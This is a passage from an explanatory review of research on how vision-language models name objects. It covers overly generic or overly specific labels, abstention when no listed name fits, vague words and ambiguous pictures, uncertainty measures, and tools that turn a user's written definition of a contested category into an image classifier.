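| | Best of 64 | 74.2 | 5.0 | 18.7 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Cars, aircraft | Original | 4.0 | 12.8 | 74.5 | 0.6 | 8.1 |
| | Told to be specific | 12.8 | 29.3 | 45.6 | 1.3 | 11.0 |
| | Trained | 26.2 | 54.2 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 14.5 |
| | Best of 64 | 32.5 | 42.6 | 24.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

On cars and aircraft, the original model was rarely wrong, mainly because its answers were little more specific than "car" or "airplane". Angheben and colleagues take the best-of-64 results as evidence that the model has learned the narrower names but seldom produces them. This probably overstates what it has learned. The selection uses the correct label, and guessing among a few similar aircraft will often produce the right name in 64 tries.

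Telling the model to be specific produced narrower answers and somewhat more mistakes. Training that rewarded only exact or narrower answers raised the share of wrong answers on flowers, food and pets to 21.5%. The researchers' own method sets a separate standard for each picture. The model makes ten attempts, a second language model grades them, and every attempt as good as the best one earns a reward. The answer "bird" therefore earns a reward if the model can do no better, but not if one of the ten attempts is correctly "warbler".

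The researchers trained the model on 3,000 bird photographs, and it became more specific about flowers and cars too. The share of wrong answers stayed at about 15% for flowers, food and pets, which supports their claim that the method doesn't compromise correctness, but it rose from 8.1% to 14.5% for cars and aircraft.

The trained model also stopped declining to answer. Declining is rewarded only if none of the ten attempts is even generically correct, and a generic answer such as "bird" is almost always available.

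How specific a label should be depends on what the answer is for, though all of this treats the narrowest label as the ideal. "Bird" is enough for someone sorting holiday photographs but too broad for an ornithologist. A model trained to be specific could also give an undescribed beetle the name of the nearest known species. Free answering replaces the problem of the missing name with two others, how to score the answer and how specific it should be. Users can settle the second by saying what the answer is for, which they can't do with CLIP's bare list of names.

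### Saying that no name fits

A model that is given a list of names can still give an answer that isn't on it. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, annotators found that 1,345 of the 31,250 photographs showed nothing on ImageNet's list. All four models answered outside the list more often on these pictures than on the rest (shown in the table of closed-list results), but GPT-4o still gave a listed name for 84% of them and InternVL3.5 for 97%. Scoring against the corrected labels counts any answer to these pictures as right, even a false name.

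When the models answered with something outside the list, it was usually another name. Some form of "I don't know" made up 6.4% of GPT-4o's answers outside the list, or about 105 of 31,250 pictures. Qwen3-VL never gave such an answer. The prompt required a name from the list, so the models were also following instructions when they chose one.

Models also do poorly on tests that let them reject every listed name. Atabuzzaman and colleagues removed the right option from questions about birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and food, and included "None of the above". Accuracy fell to between 3% and 33.5%. One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 76.1% on the birds when the right species was among the options and all the options were long.

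*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tests newer models on multimodal reasoning instead of object naming. With a standard instruction about abstaining, GPT-5 abstained on 4.9% of the questions that had no answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1.2%. A much stronger instruction raised these figures to 37.2% and 41.7%. GPT-5's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 68.3% to 61.8%, while Claude's fell by only a point. Much of the models' failure to abstain therefore depends on the prompt. Both models date from 2025, and none of the studies in this section tests a model released in 2026.

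Declining is the right response to the fox because its name is missing from the list. It is less clearly right for Waismann's giant cat when "cat" is on the list, because nobody has settled whether "cat" applies to it. Miller's design and LAION-C both leave out such cases.

Training can make models decline more often, but they may lose correct answers. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, measured both effects on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. One existing method chose "none of the above" for 64.7% of the unanswerable questions and lost 62 answers that had been correct. Zhang's method adds a small classifier that reads the model's scores for the first token of its reply. It switches the answer to "none of the above" when the scores indicate that no option fits, and otherwise leaves the model's answer unchanged. This method caught 74.1% of the unanswerable questions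 and lost eight correct answers. Ordinary training to refuse caught more of the unanswerable questions than Zhang's method but lost more correct answers.

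## Vague words and ambiguous pictures

A name on the list may still be a borderline fit for a picture. Competent speakers disagree about some uses of vague words such as "bowl" and "many". Psychologists and linguists measured this disagreement long before vision-language models existed, and their results suggest what to expect from a model.

### Cups, bowls and bookends

In a study published in 1973, the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of cups, mugs, bowls and shapes in between. People named the typical shapes consistently but gave conflicting names to the in-between ones, such as a vessel too tall for a bowl and too wide for a cup, according to *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (Misra and Rayz, 2021).

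McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students in two separate sessions whether the first item in each of 540 word pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", belonged to the category named by the second. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, about clear cases such as chairs (furniture) and cucumbers (not furniture). On intermediate cases such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers between sessions.

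A split vote can have two causes. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, supposes that 60% of people say chess is a sport and 40% say it isn't. Everyone might be unsure, with a 0.6 chance of saying yes, or 60% might firmly believe it and 40% firmly reject it. In both cases, two people picked at random disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. But if everyone is unsure, one person asked twice also gives different answers 48% of the time, while people with firm views never change theirs. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students changed their answers less often than they disagreed with one another, so Hampton concludes that both causes contributed to the disagreement.

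He also plotted the students' answers on 482 items against separate ratings of how typical each item was of its category. The share of students who said yes rose along an S-shaped curve. Hampton's explanation is that people say yes when a thing is similar enough to their idea of the category, and that "similar enough" varies between people and occasions. One version of his curve gives the share M who say yes at similarity S, where L is the point below which nobody does and H the point above which everybody does:

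M = 2·((S − L)/(H − L))², from L to the midpoint

M = 1 − 2·((H − S)/(H − L))², from the midpoint to H

### Matching the spread

Suppose that nobody calls a vessel a bowl if it is as wide as it is tall, and everybody does if it is twice as wide as it is tall. If S is the ratio of width to height, the curve gives the shares in the second column below. The third column is for a hypothetical model that always gives the more common answer.

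| Width ÷ height | People who say "bowl" | Model's "bowl" answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1.25 | 12.5% | 0% | 12.5 |
| 1.4 | 32% | 0% | 32 |
| 1.6 | 68% | 100% | 32 |
| 1.75 | 87.5% | 100% | 12.5 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If researchers scored this model against the majority label, it would be right every time, yet it treats the vessel at 1.6 as if nobody could doubt that it was a bowl. A model that had learned how people use "bowl" would give one answer at the ends and divide its answers in the middle, in about the same proportions as people do. The gap in the last column is the measure that *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses for moral dilemmas described in text:

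Δ = |P_human(yes) − P_model(yes)|

The researchers put each dilemma to a language model as many times as people had judged it, then compared the two shares.

This standard makes sense only where people can see all the relevant facts. The people who couldn't name pet breeds also gave varied answers, but those were guesses, and there is no reason for a model to copy them. The standard also doesn't require a model to give different users different answers at random. The model could tell every user that about two thirds of people would call the vessel at 1.6 a bowl.

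A model's answers should also vary as people's do. *SceneGram* (2025) collected names for tangrams, abstract figures made of geometric pieces, shown to people and models in different scenes. In one example, ten people called a figure a crab (four times), a bowl (twice), a dog, a seal, the letter C and a spaceship. Ten answers from LLaVA 7b were house (three times), square (twice), diamond (twice), triangle, parallelogram and box. Each group gave six different names, but none appeared in both. *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (2024) also sampled models repeatedly to imitate many speakers, and found a weak to moderate match with the names people gave to common and uncommon objects.

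### Three reasons for a split answer

Answers can split because the picture is unclear. If a photograph is so blurred that a vessel could be a cup or a bowl, a sharper photograph may settle it. The duck–rabbit drawing has sharp lines, but people can see it as either animal. A fuller drawing would likewise settle which one it shows.

They can also split over a word with several meanings, such as "crane", until someone says which one they mean. *LaViSA* (2026) tests a related problem, sentences with more than one possible structure. In "she saw the man with the telescope", either person could have the telescope, and a picture can show who does. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, did best overall. Most models did best at working out what a phrase like "with the telescope" belongs to, and worse on sentences that leave words out or join several things with "and".

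Even when the picture is clear and the word has one relevant meaning, the object may be a borderline case. People who know what "bowl" means would still disagree about whether a vessel one and a half times as wide as it is tall is a bowl, even with a sharp photograph and the vessel's exact measurements. More information about the vessel or the word would not settle the question. Someone would have to decide how wide a vessel must be, relative to its height, to count as a bowl.

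How unsure people feel doesn't reliably separate these cases. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had people judge whether a statement followed from a text, and then whether it followed from a picture. With pictures, disagreement fell for some statements, rose for others, and showed no clear overall decrease, although the researchers had expected one. People remained confident in both conditions, so at least some of them disagreed because they firmly held different interpretations. The vision-language models matched the distribution of human answers less well with pictures than with text, and their uncertainty was only weakly related to people's.

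### "Few" and "many"

Quantity words make vagueness easy to study, because researchers can count the objects. In *VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025), 203 native English speakers rated statements such as "There are many apples in the image" on a slider from "completely inaccurate" to "completely accurate". The statements used "few", "a few", "some", "many", "a lot of" or no quantity word. The 1,089 photographs showed between 2 and 100 objects of one kind, with the same number of photographs in each range of three counts. Each participant rated 100 statements, for a total of 20,300 ratings, or about three for each pairing of statement and photograph.

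The number of objects had the strongest effect on people's ratings. In the statistical model, a higher count raised ratings for "a lot of" (estimated effect 0.42) and lowered them for "a few" (−0.38). The object's usual size in real life had a smaller effect (0.17 for "a lot of" and −0.11 for "a few"), as did the share of the picture that the objects filled (0.06 and −0.10). About half the variation in the ratings remained unexplained. Wong and colleagues point out that 20 toddlers at a conference might count as many, although 20 people would not.

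The researchers tested five open models from 2023 and 2024 in three ways. They measured the probability of each statement as the answer to "How would you describe the amount of apples in the image?", replacing "apples" with the relevant object. They asked the models to rate each statement from 0 to 100. Finally, they listed all six statements as multiple-choice options and measured the probability of each option.

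The table gives Pearson's correlation between the models' probabilities and people's ratings. It is 1 if the two have a perfect increasing linear relationship and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

| Model and method | few | a few | some | many | a lot of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, statement | −0.18 | −0.19 | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| InstructBLIP, statement | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
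| LLaVA-NeXT, statement | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, multiple choice | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, statement | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, multiple choice | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Molmo, statement | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.07 | −0.17 | −0.21 |
| Molmo, multiple choice | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Even at the highest correlation, 0.54, the model's probabilities account for only about 29% of the variation in people's ratings (0.54² ≈ 0.29). Agreement also depended heavily on the question. Molmo's probabilities for "a lot of" correlated negatively with people's ratings under one method and positively under the other. When the researchers asked "How would you describe the image?" instead of asking about the amount, the similarity to people's ratings disappeared.

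When asked for ratings from 0 to 100, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP mostly failed to return a number. The other three models mostly chose values near 0 or 100, as though every statement were simply true or false. The two LLaVA models accepted "some" regardless of the count. Wong and colleagues suggest that these models took "There are some apples" to mean only that apples were present. Post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, may explain why a model's ratings don't match its own probabilities. GPT-4o mini was similarly inconsistent when it rated invented names but rarely used them.

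For "many" and "a lot of", the count also influenced LLaVA-OneVision most, followed by the object's usual size. For "few", "a few" and "some", the count had almost no effect on the model's probabilities beyond its effect on the plain statement. The model therefore resembles people for words that suggest large numbers but not for those that suggest small ones.

VAQUUM averages people's ratings, so it doesn't measure how much they disagree. An average of 50 could come from three people who all chose 50, or from three who chose 0, 50 and 100. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may hide meaningful disagreement. *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying* did compare distributions, and none of its three models correlated with people's choices among nine quantity words. Its researchers suspect that the models were simply bad at counting.

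### Duck or rabbit

Pictures that can be seen in two ways allow a more detailed comparison between models and people. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, tested five models from the LLaVA family on the duck–rabbit drawing. Models may have memorised this drawing, so the researchers also generated 50 pictures that look like a duck one way up and a rabbit after a quarter turn. They asked the models to "List every animal in the image, each in one word", began the reply with "I see a", and used the probabilities of the next word to measure which animal each model was more likely to name.

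They rotated each picture one degree at a time. All five models favoured the duck when the original drawing was upright, and a slight turn was enough to make the rabbit more likely. For 37 to 44 of the 50 generated pictures, depending on the model, the answer switched at a particular angle. The researchers located that angle by fitting a logistic curve:

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − θ₀)))

Here θ is the rotation, θ₀ the angle at which duck and rabbit are equally likely, and k the steepness of the change. If θ₀ were 10° and k were 0.3, the probability of rabbit would be 18% at 5°, 50% at 10° and 82% at 15°. The researchers say the models' switch resembles the reversal found in people, but they don't compare the two curves point by point, so the models' switch could be much sharper or more gradual.

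Other cues shifted the answers. A red circle near the rabbit's mouth made "rabbit" more likely, and one near the duck's beak made "duck" more likely. These are roughly the places people look when they see each animal. Adding "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter" to the question also made "rabbit" more likely. The same hints had almost no effect on a picture of an ordinary duck, so they influenced the choice between readings that the picture allowed and didn't make the models report an animal that wasn't there.

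The models almost always named one animal, although the question asked for all of them. Near the angle where the two animals were equally likely, replies naming several animals received only about 10% of the probability in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model the paper reports in most detail. For a picture of a duck beside a rabbit, such replies received at least 98%. When asked how many objects the picture contained, the models answered "1" for the ambiguous drawings and "2" for the pair. Takatsuki and colleagues compare this with human perception, since people also see only one animal at a time in such drawings.

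Someone who knows the duck-rabbit drawing can say that it could be either animal. The models gave duck and rabbit nearly equal probabilities at that angle, but a user who read a single reply would learn of only one. Some models named both after a hint that the picture contained two animals, so those models could report both but did not do so by default.

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (2024), an earlier and broader test, covered 12 models and many more ambiguous figures. Rotating the image was one of the few visual changes that had much effect, but rewording the prompt or replacing a label with a synonym often changed the answer. Takatsuki and colleagues confirmed the basic pattern in four models outside the LLaVA family, but the models are mostly from 2023 and 2024.

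### Measuring doubt with noisy copies

If a model gives only one reading, asking it again several times might reveal uncertainty. To calculate semantic entropy, an existing measure of that uncertainty, researchers sample several answers to the same question, group those with the same meaning and work out how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. The entropy is zero if every answer means the same thing. Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, found that vision-language models often repeat a wrong answer when they process a picture confidently, so semantic entropy fails to detect the error.

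Their alternative changes the picture slightly and keeps the question the same:

1. The model answers the question about the original picture, always choosing its most probable words. This is the answer whose reliability the method estimates.
2. The researchers make ten copies of the picture with a little random noise in each, and the model gives one randomly sampled answer per copy.
3. A second language model groups answers that mean the same thing.
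4. The method picks the most central answer in each group as its representative.
5. It calculates how far apart the representatives are in meaning, giving larger groups more weight.

The final score is

u = Σ_{k≠k'} w_k·w_k'·d(p_k, p_k')

where w_k is the share of answers in group k, p_k is the group's representative and d is the distance in meaning. Suppose six of the ten answers are "pouch", three "bag" and one "pocket", with invented distances of 0.5 between pouch and bag, 0.4 between pouch and pocket, and 0.8 between bag and pocket. Each pair counts twice, once in each order, so u = 2 × (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.276. Ten answers of "pouch" would give zero.

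Huy and colleagues avoid rewording the question because its wording can influence answers more than the picture does. When they varied both, answers with the same meaning tended to share a question wording more than a noisy copy of the picture. For Qwen2.5-VL, the most common wording accounted for an average of 54% of the answers in each same-meaning group, and the most common noisy copy for 39%.

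The uncertainty score was evaluated by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AOKVQA questions need general knowledge as well as the picture. VILP has 900 items, 600 of them "adversarial", meaning the question suggests an answer that the picture contradicts. VLM-are-biased has 458 misleading items that invite a memorised answer.

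| Test set | Model | Semantic entropy | Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOKVQA | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| AOKVQA | Gemma 3 | 0.732 | 0.778 |
| VILP | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.535 | 0.650 |
| VILP | Gemma 3 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| VLM-are-biased | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.728 | 0.826 |
| VLM-are-biased | Gemma 3 | 0.700 | 0.776 |

The new score did better in every row, although the improvement for Gemma 3 on VILP is negligible. To check that the noise tests what the model sees, the researchers added it only to the objects mentioned in the questions and answers. This gave an AUC of 0.791 on AOKVQA, compared with 0.783 for noise over the whole picture. Noise everywhere except on those objects still gave 0.752, so much of the score's usefulness doesn't depend on disturbing the relevant objects.

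Huy and colleagues describe these pictures as visually ambiguous, but every item has one correct answer. The score detects when a model is likely to be wrong, and AUC can't be calculated for a picture that people reasonably read in two ways. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer is "bag" and the model's answer, "pouch", is marked wrong, even though a pouch is a small bag and many speakers would accept both words.

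The score may also miss borderline objects. Noise slightly blurs a photograph of a vessel between a cup and a bowl but doesn't change the vessel's proportions. A model that had learned to call everything below a certain width a cup could answer "cup" ten times and score zero, even if people were evenly divided over the same photograph.

### No test yet from cup to bowl

No published study appears to have tested vision-language models on Labov's series of vessels, or on pictures that change gradually from one familiar category into another. Rotating the duck–rabbit produces a similar curve, but the drawing never becomes a borderline duck. The gradually altered objects with invented names come closer to such a test, though their names had no established use for a model to learn.

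Colours form a continuum with familiar names. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds that models agree well with people on typical colours but diverge significantly on less typical ones, where borderline cases lie. The models commonly used 21 colour terms, compared with the 11 basic ones in human studies, and gave the same colour different names depending on the object. Some divergence is expected, since people also differ in how they name colours.

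Models may nevertheless have learned more about gradual boundaries than their answers show. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025), a model judged how similar pairs of natural objects were, and the researchers arranged the objects so that similar ones lay close together. A standard theory of categorisation holds that people classify a thing by its similarity to remembered examples. This theory predicted people's classifications better with the model's arrangement than with one built from people's similarity judgments. The researchers suggest that the model captured a "denoised" version of human perception. If so, the arrangement would be a good guide to where the average boundary lies, but the discarded noise might include real differences between people.

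A model that answers consistently may not be more accurate. *Leveraging Multimodal LLMs for Built Environment and Housing Attribute Assessment* (2026) asked six experts and three models to choose one category for each of several features of buildings and their surroundings in street photographs. Each model's judgments correlated with the experts' at above 0.78. Models that concentrated their answers on fewer categories gave more stable results, but weren't necessarily closer to the experts. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts slightly less than the other models did, which the researchers think may reflect a tendency towards more uniform answers. The experts judged only 25 photographs, so a small difference between models could easily be chance.

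## Writing a definition for a contested category

When people disagree about whether a wide cup is a bowl, one of them can settle this for a particular purpose by writing a definition. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers at Google and several universities built three systems that turn one person's idea of a contested category into an image classifier. The earliest relies mainly on pictures the person labels, and the later ones rely increasingly on a written definition.

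### Labelling the pictures yourself

In *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023), 14 volunteers each built a classifier for one concept. Some concepts were fairly clear, such as "pie chart", and others were open to dispute, such as "gourmet tuna" and "healthy dish". The researchers gave each volunteer the concept's name and a brief description and left the interpretation to them. The volunteer with "stop sign" counted only real signs in traffic, not drawings, stickers or posters, because the concept was inspired by self-driving cars, which should ignore a stop sign on a poster.

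Volunteers typed phrases for what belonged in the category and, if they liked, for what didn't, such as "canned tuna" when the category was gourmet tuna. A CLIP-style model found matching web pictures, and each volunteer marked 100 of them as in or out of the category. The system trained a small classifier on those pictures' vectors, then chose 100 more pictures that the classifier was least certain about for the volunteer to mark. After five rounds of this, each volunteer had judged 600 pictures. The whole process took 24 minutes on average.

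Stretcu and colleagues also tested whether other people could do the labelling. The volunteers wrote instructions for paid crowd workers and included the difficult cases they had found. On the seven concepts that were hardest for a model given only the name, classifiers trained on the crowd's labels did worse on average than those trained on the volunteers' own labels, even when the crowd labelled five times as many pictures.

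### Letting a language model write the definition

*Modeling Collaborator* (Toubal, Avinash and colleagues, 2024) gives most of the work of classifying pictures to a language model, PaLM 2. The user names a concept and can add a description. If they don't, PaLM 2 writes one, which the user can edit. PaLM 2 then breaks the concept into simple questions, such as "is the food tuna" and "is it tuna steak". For each picture, PaLI-X, a multimodal model, answers the questions and writes a caption. PaLM 2 uses the answers and the caption to decide whether the picture fits the concept.

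The system labels about 3,000 pictures this way to train a small classifier. The user labels 100, and the system uses those labels to choose among six versions of the procedure. Toubal and colleagues say this replaces about 2,000 labels, although Stretcu's volunteers had trained their classifiers on 600 labels.

The table shows how well the resulting classifiers matched the volunteers' own verdicts on test pictures. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall over all possible thresholds.

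| Concept | Volunteer, 600 labels | Crowd, 600 labels | Crowd, 3,000 labels | Modeling Collaborator, 3,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy dish | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Gourmet tuna | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Stop sign | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Pointing hand | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Average of seven hard concepts | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Average of seven easy concepts | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

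On healthy dishes, the crowd's extra labels didn't help. Random mistakes should matter less with more labels, so the crowd workers probably had a consistently different idea of a healthy dish, despite the volunteer's instructions. But they did about as badly on stop signs, where the volunteer's rule was clear, so some of the loss probably came from workers who overlooked the instructions. Each row also reflects a single volunteer, who supplied the correct answers as well as some of the labels.

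Modeling Collaborator matched the volunteers' average on the hard concepts only because of one concept, the pointing hand. Without it, the volunteers average 0.61 and the system 0.56.

Toubal and colleagues also checked the system's own labels, before any training, using F1, which balances precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When asked whether a picture showed a healthy dish, PaLI-X on its own found every healthy dish, but only 38% of the pictures it accepted showed one. This gave it an F1 of 0.55. The paper reports an F1 of 0.61 for Modeling Collaborator, although the precision (0.84) and recall (0.61) it lists would give 0.71. Across the seven hard concepts, Modeling Collaborator raised F1 only from 0.65 to 0.68, and for gourmet tuna F1 stayed at 0.67.

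The system's printed reason for rejecting a plate of stuffed tomatoes, which it described as gourmet and containing tuna, was that the picture did not show the fish itself. By that standard, it should also have rejected a tuna sushi roll, which it accepted.

### Healthy food and the creamy salad

Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agile Deliberation* that people often don't know exactly what they mean by a category until they see difficult cases. They interviewed five professional content moderators and studied 20 definitions that professionals had written. The moderators usually sketched a definition and then looked for pictures that were hard to classify. For "beautiful images", they might include city parks and exclude factories, then find a factory site that had been turned into a park. The moderators said finding such pictures was the slow part.

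Agile Deliberation does this searching for the user. The paper's running example is "healthy food", and it illustrates several steps with creamy salads.

If a concept's name combines several ideas, the system first uses a language model to separate them, so "people exercising" becomes "people" and "exercises". For each idea, the system proposes kinds of pictures that might or might not belong, with samples, and the user includes, excludes or drops each kind.

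One starting definition of healthy food included prepared dishes made mostly of healthy ingredients, such as salads and grain bowls, and healthy drinks such as smoothies. It excluded raw ingredients, scenes in which food isn't the main subject, and processed food such as pizza, mayonnaise and whipped cream. A picture counts as healthy food if it fits at least one included kind and no excluded kind. A strict reader would therefore reject a salad with a teaspoon of mayonnaise on it, though many people who had agreed to both lists would accept it.

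To find such conflicts, a language model writes search phrases for pictures the definition may not settle, such as "salads with heavy mayo dressings". The system retrieves 50 to 100 pictures per phrase, removes near-duplicates and groups those that look alike. It chooses which group to show next by a score:

score = 0.5m + 0.3c + 0.15u + 0.05s

Of the pictures the user has seen from a group, m is the share the classifier got wrong and c is the share the user commented on. The value u is higher when more of the group is unseen, and s measures how much the user's ratings vary. Suppose m, c, u and s are 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 for creamy salads, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 for fruit juices. The salads score 0.485 and the juices 0.25, so the user sees more salads.

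The system then takes 25 pictures from the chosen group. For each one, a multimodal model classifies the picture and writes a sentence about a gap in the definition that could explain why the user might disagree. The system shows the user at least five pictures whose sentences are similar, so each round is about one question, such as how much creamy dressing a healthy salad can have. Agile Modeling would have chosen the pictures with probabilities closest to 50%. Wang and colleagues avoid this because the probabilities of generative models often don't match the cases that people find doubtful.

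The user marks each picture as in or out of scope and sees the classifier's decision and reason alongside. If the user and the classifier disagree, the user adds a short explanation. The paper's example is "too much cream in this salad; a light drizzle can be in-scope".

A language model expands such comments into full sentences and writes five new versions of the definition. The system keeps the three that best fit the verdicts from the current round, and then picks the one that best fits all the verdicts so far:

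d_(t+1) = the version d in C_t with the highest F1(f_d, L_t)

C_t is the set of candidate versions in round t, f_d is the classifier that follows version d, and L_t is every picture the user has judged.

Suppose the user has judged 15 pictures and accepted eight. A version of the definition that bans creamy dressings matches five pictures, all of which the user accepted. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 5/8, so its F1 is 0.77. A version that allows a light drizzle matches nine pictures, seven of which the user accepted, so its F1 is 0.82. The system chooses the second version, although it matches two pictures that the user rejected. The user can edit the wording before the next round.

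### Nine people and 18 sessions

Nine people from the researchers' own organisation, none of whom had worked professionally in content moderation, tried the system. Each had two sessions of about 90 minutes, one with Agile Deliberation and one in which they searched for pictures and rewrote the definition by hand. Each person worked on a different concept in each session, because nobody can define the same concept from scratch twice. The concepts were "healthy food" and "paid to play", a moderation category for pictures that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment.

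Each participant spent about 45 minutes on a definition, then judged 200 new pictures. These judgments served as the correct answers for that person's classifier. The table gives the average F1, with the standard deviation across participants in brackets. The classifier was always Gemini 2.5 Flash, a multimodal model from 2025. For the middle column, Gemini 2.5 Pro used Modeling Collaborator's method to expand the starting description without help from the user.

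| Concept and method | Starting description | Expanded by a language model | Participant's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 (0.07) | 0.53 (0.09) | 0.59 (0.06) |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 (0.08) | 0.47 (0.14) | 0.51 (0.05) |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 (0.15) | 0.50 (0.14) | 0.58 (0.10) |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 (0.02) | 0.78 (0.03) | 0.79 (0.07) |

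The language model's expansions helped little, as with GPT-3's class descriptions for CLIP, and they lowered the score for one group. The participants' own definitions in Agile Deliberation raised F1 by 0.11 and 0.10. These definitions mostly made the classifier stricter. On healthy food, precision rose from 0.33 to 0.44 and recall fell from 0.99 to 0.84. More than half the pictures the final classifier accepted were still ones the participant had rejected.

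The two healthy-food groups show how contested the category is. With the same starting description, Gemini's precision was 0.33 for one group and 0.73 for the other. If Gemini gave the same verdicts on the 200 pictures both times, the second group must have accepted more than twice as many of the pictures Gemini called healthy. That group's view was already close to Gemini's, so their definitions could improve little on the starting description.

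The study is too small to show much about the size of the benefit. Each figure in the table averages only four or five people, and Wang and colleagues report no significance test for the F1 scores. The standard deviations are as large as some of the gains, though they measure differences between people, not how consistently each person's score improved. Agile Deliberation's advantage over working by hand was three points on "paid to play". On healthy food the comparison means little, because the two groups began so far apart. The researchers didn't test the parts of the system separately, so the benefit might come mainly from seeing borderline pictures or from the automatic rewriting.

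Using the participants' verdicts as the correct answers is also a problem, because they gave them after 45 minutes of sorting pictures into kinds the system had suggested. The starting description is therefore scored against opinions the system may have helped to form. This doesn't make the opinions wrong, but part of the gain may reflect people adopting the system's distinctions. No one checked whether participants would give the same verdicts a week later, and McCloskey and Glucksberg's students often changed their minds about intermediate cases between sessions.

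The participants unanimously preferred Agile Deliberation. They reported statistically significant reductions in effort (3.11 against 4.67) and stress (1.67 against 3.00). But they rated the ease of writing a comprehensive definition almost the same, at 4.11 with the system and 4.00 by hand.

### Rules and unforeseen cases

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compares two ways of teaching a rule. A father can take off his hat as he enters a church and tell his son that this is the right way to behave, or he can state the rule that every man and boy must do so. The son who learns by example has to guess which details matter, such as which hand to use, while the stated rule seems to remove the guesswork. Users of Agile Modeling likewise teach mainly by example, and a written definition seems more certain than 600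 labelled pictures.

Hart thinks the difference is smaller than it looks. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars and buses. But anyone applying it to a child's electric toy car must ask whether the toy is enough like a car in the ways that matter, which is the kind of question the son faced about the hat. Adding rules for interpreting "vehicle" doesn't remove the difficulty, because those rules also contain general words.

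Hart argues that people can't write a rule detailed enough to settle every case because they can't foresee every combination of circumstances, and so haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. The people who banned cars from the park chose quiet over drivers' convenience, but they hadn't weighed quiet against children's play. When someone brings a toy car, they can make that choice, and their aim becomes more definite. Hart warns against fixing the meaning of "vehicle" in advance, because this settles later cases "in the dark".

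The creamy salads fit this account. A user who excludes mayonnaise as processed food may not have thought about a salad with a little of it, and has to decide on seeing one. The study also supports Hart's point about foresight. Participants working by hand tried 7.3 searches on average and often kept returning to one kind of doubtful case, such as healthy food served with fried food. One of them said, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions". Participants using the system considered a wider range of cases, such as dishes still being prepared.

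There is less evidence that people's aims changed. Participants said they understood their concepts better, but the researchers didn't ask them to judge the same pictures before and after.

Another of the researchers' tests bears on Hart's claim that a rule can't supply its own interpretation. They gave the finished definitions to two Qwen3-VL models, also from 2025. Agile Deliberation's healthy-food definitions raised F1 by 10 points with Gemini but by only 5 with either Qwen model, so the models drew different boundaries from the same words. For "paid to play", the handwritten definitions raised F1 more with the Qwen models (by 15 and 12 points) than the system's definitions did (by 6 and 10). This may be because the system chose its wording by how well Gemini applied it.

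During an Agile Deliberation session, the user sees each difficult picture before ruling on it. Afterwards, the classifier applies the final definition to every new picture without consulting the user. It rates pictures from 1 to 5, and a 4 can indicate a small ambiguity in the definition, but the system converts every rating to yes or no. Hart describes how legislatures sometimes set a broad standard, such as a "fair rate", and leave an official body to work out the details as it learns about the cases. A classifier could do something similar by sending pictures with middling ratings back to the user, although models are often bad at identifying which pictures people find doubtful.

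Waismann argues that a tighter definition can't remove doubts that nobody has foreseen, because people limit a word's meaning only in the directions that matter to them at the time. Suppose a company sells a foam that looks exactly like whipped cream and has the nutrients of a salad. A definition of "healthy food" that settles every question about creamy dressing still wouldn't settle whether this foam qualifies.

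The F1 scores can't confirm or refute this. The test pictures came from existing collections, so a perfect score would show only that the definition covered those pictures. A score of 0.58 doesn't show that the definition left cases open, because Gemini may have misapplied a clear rule or the participant may have judged carelessly.

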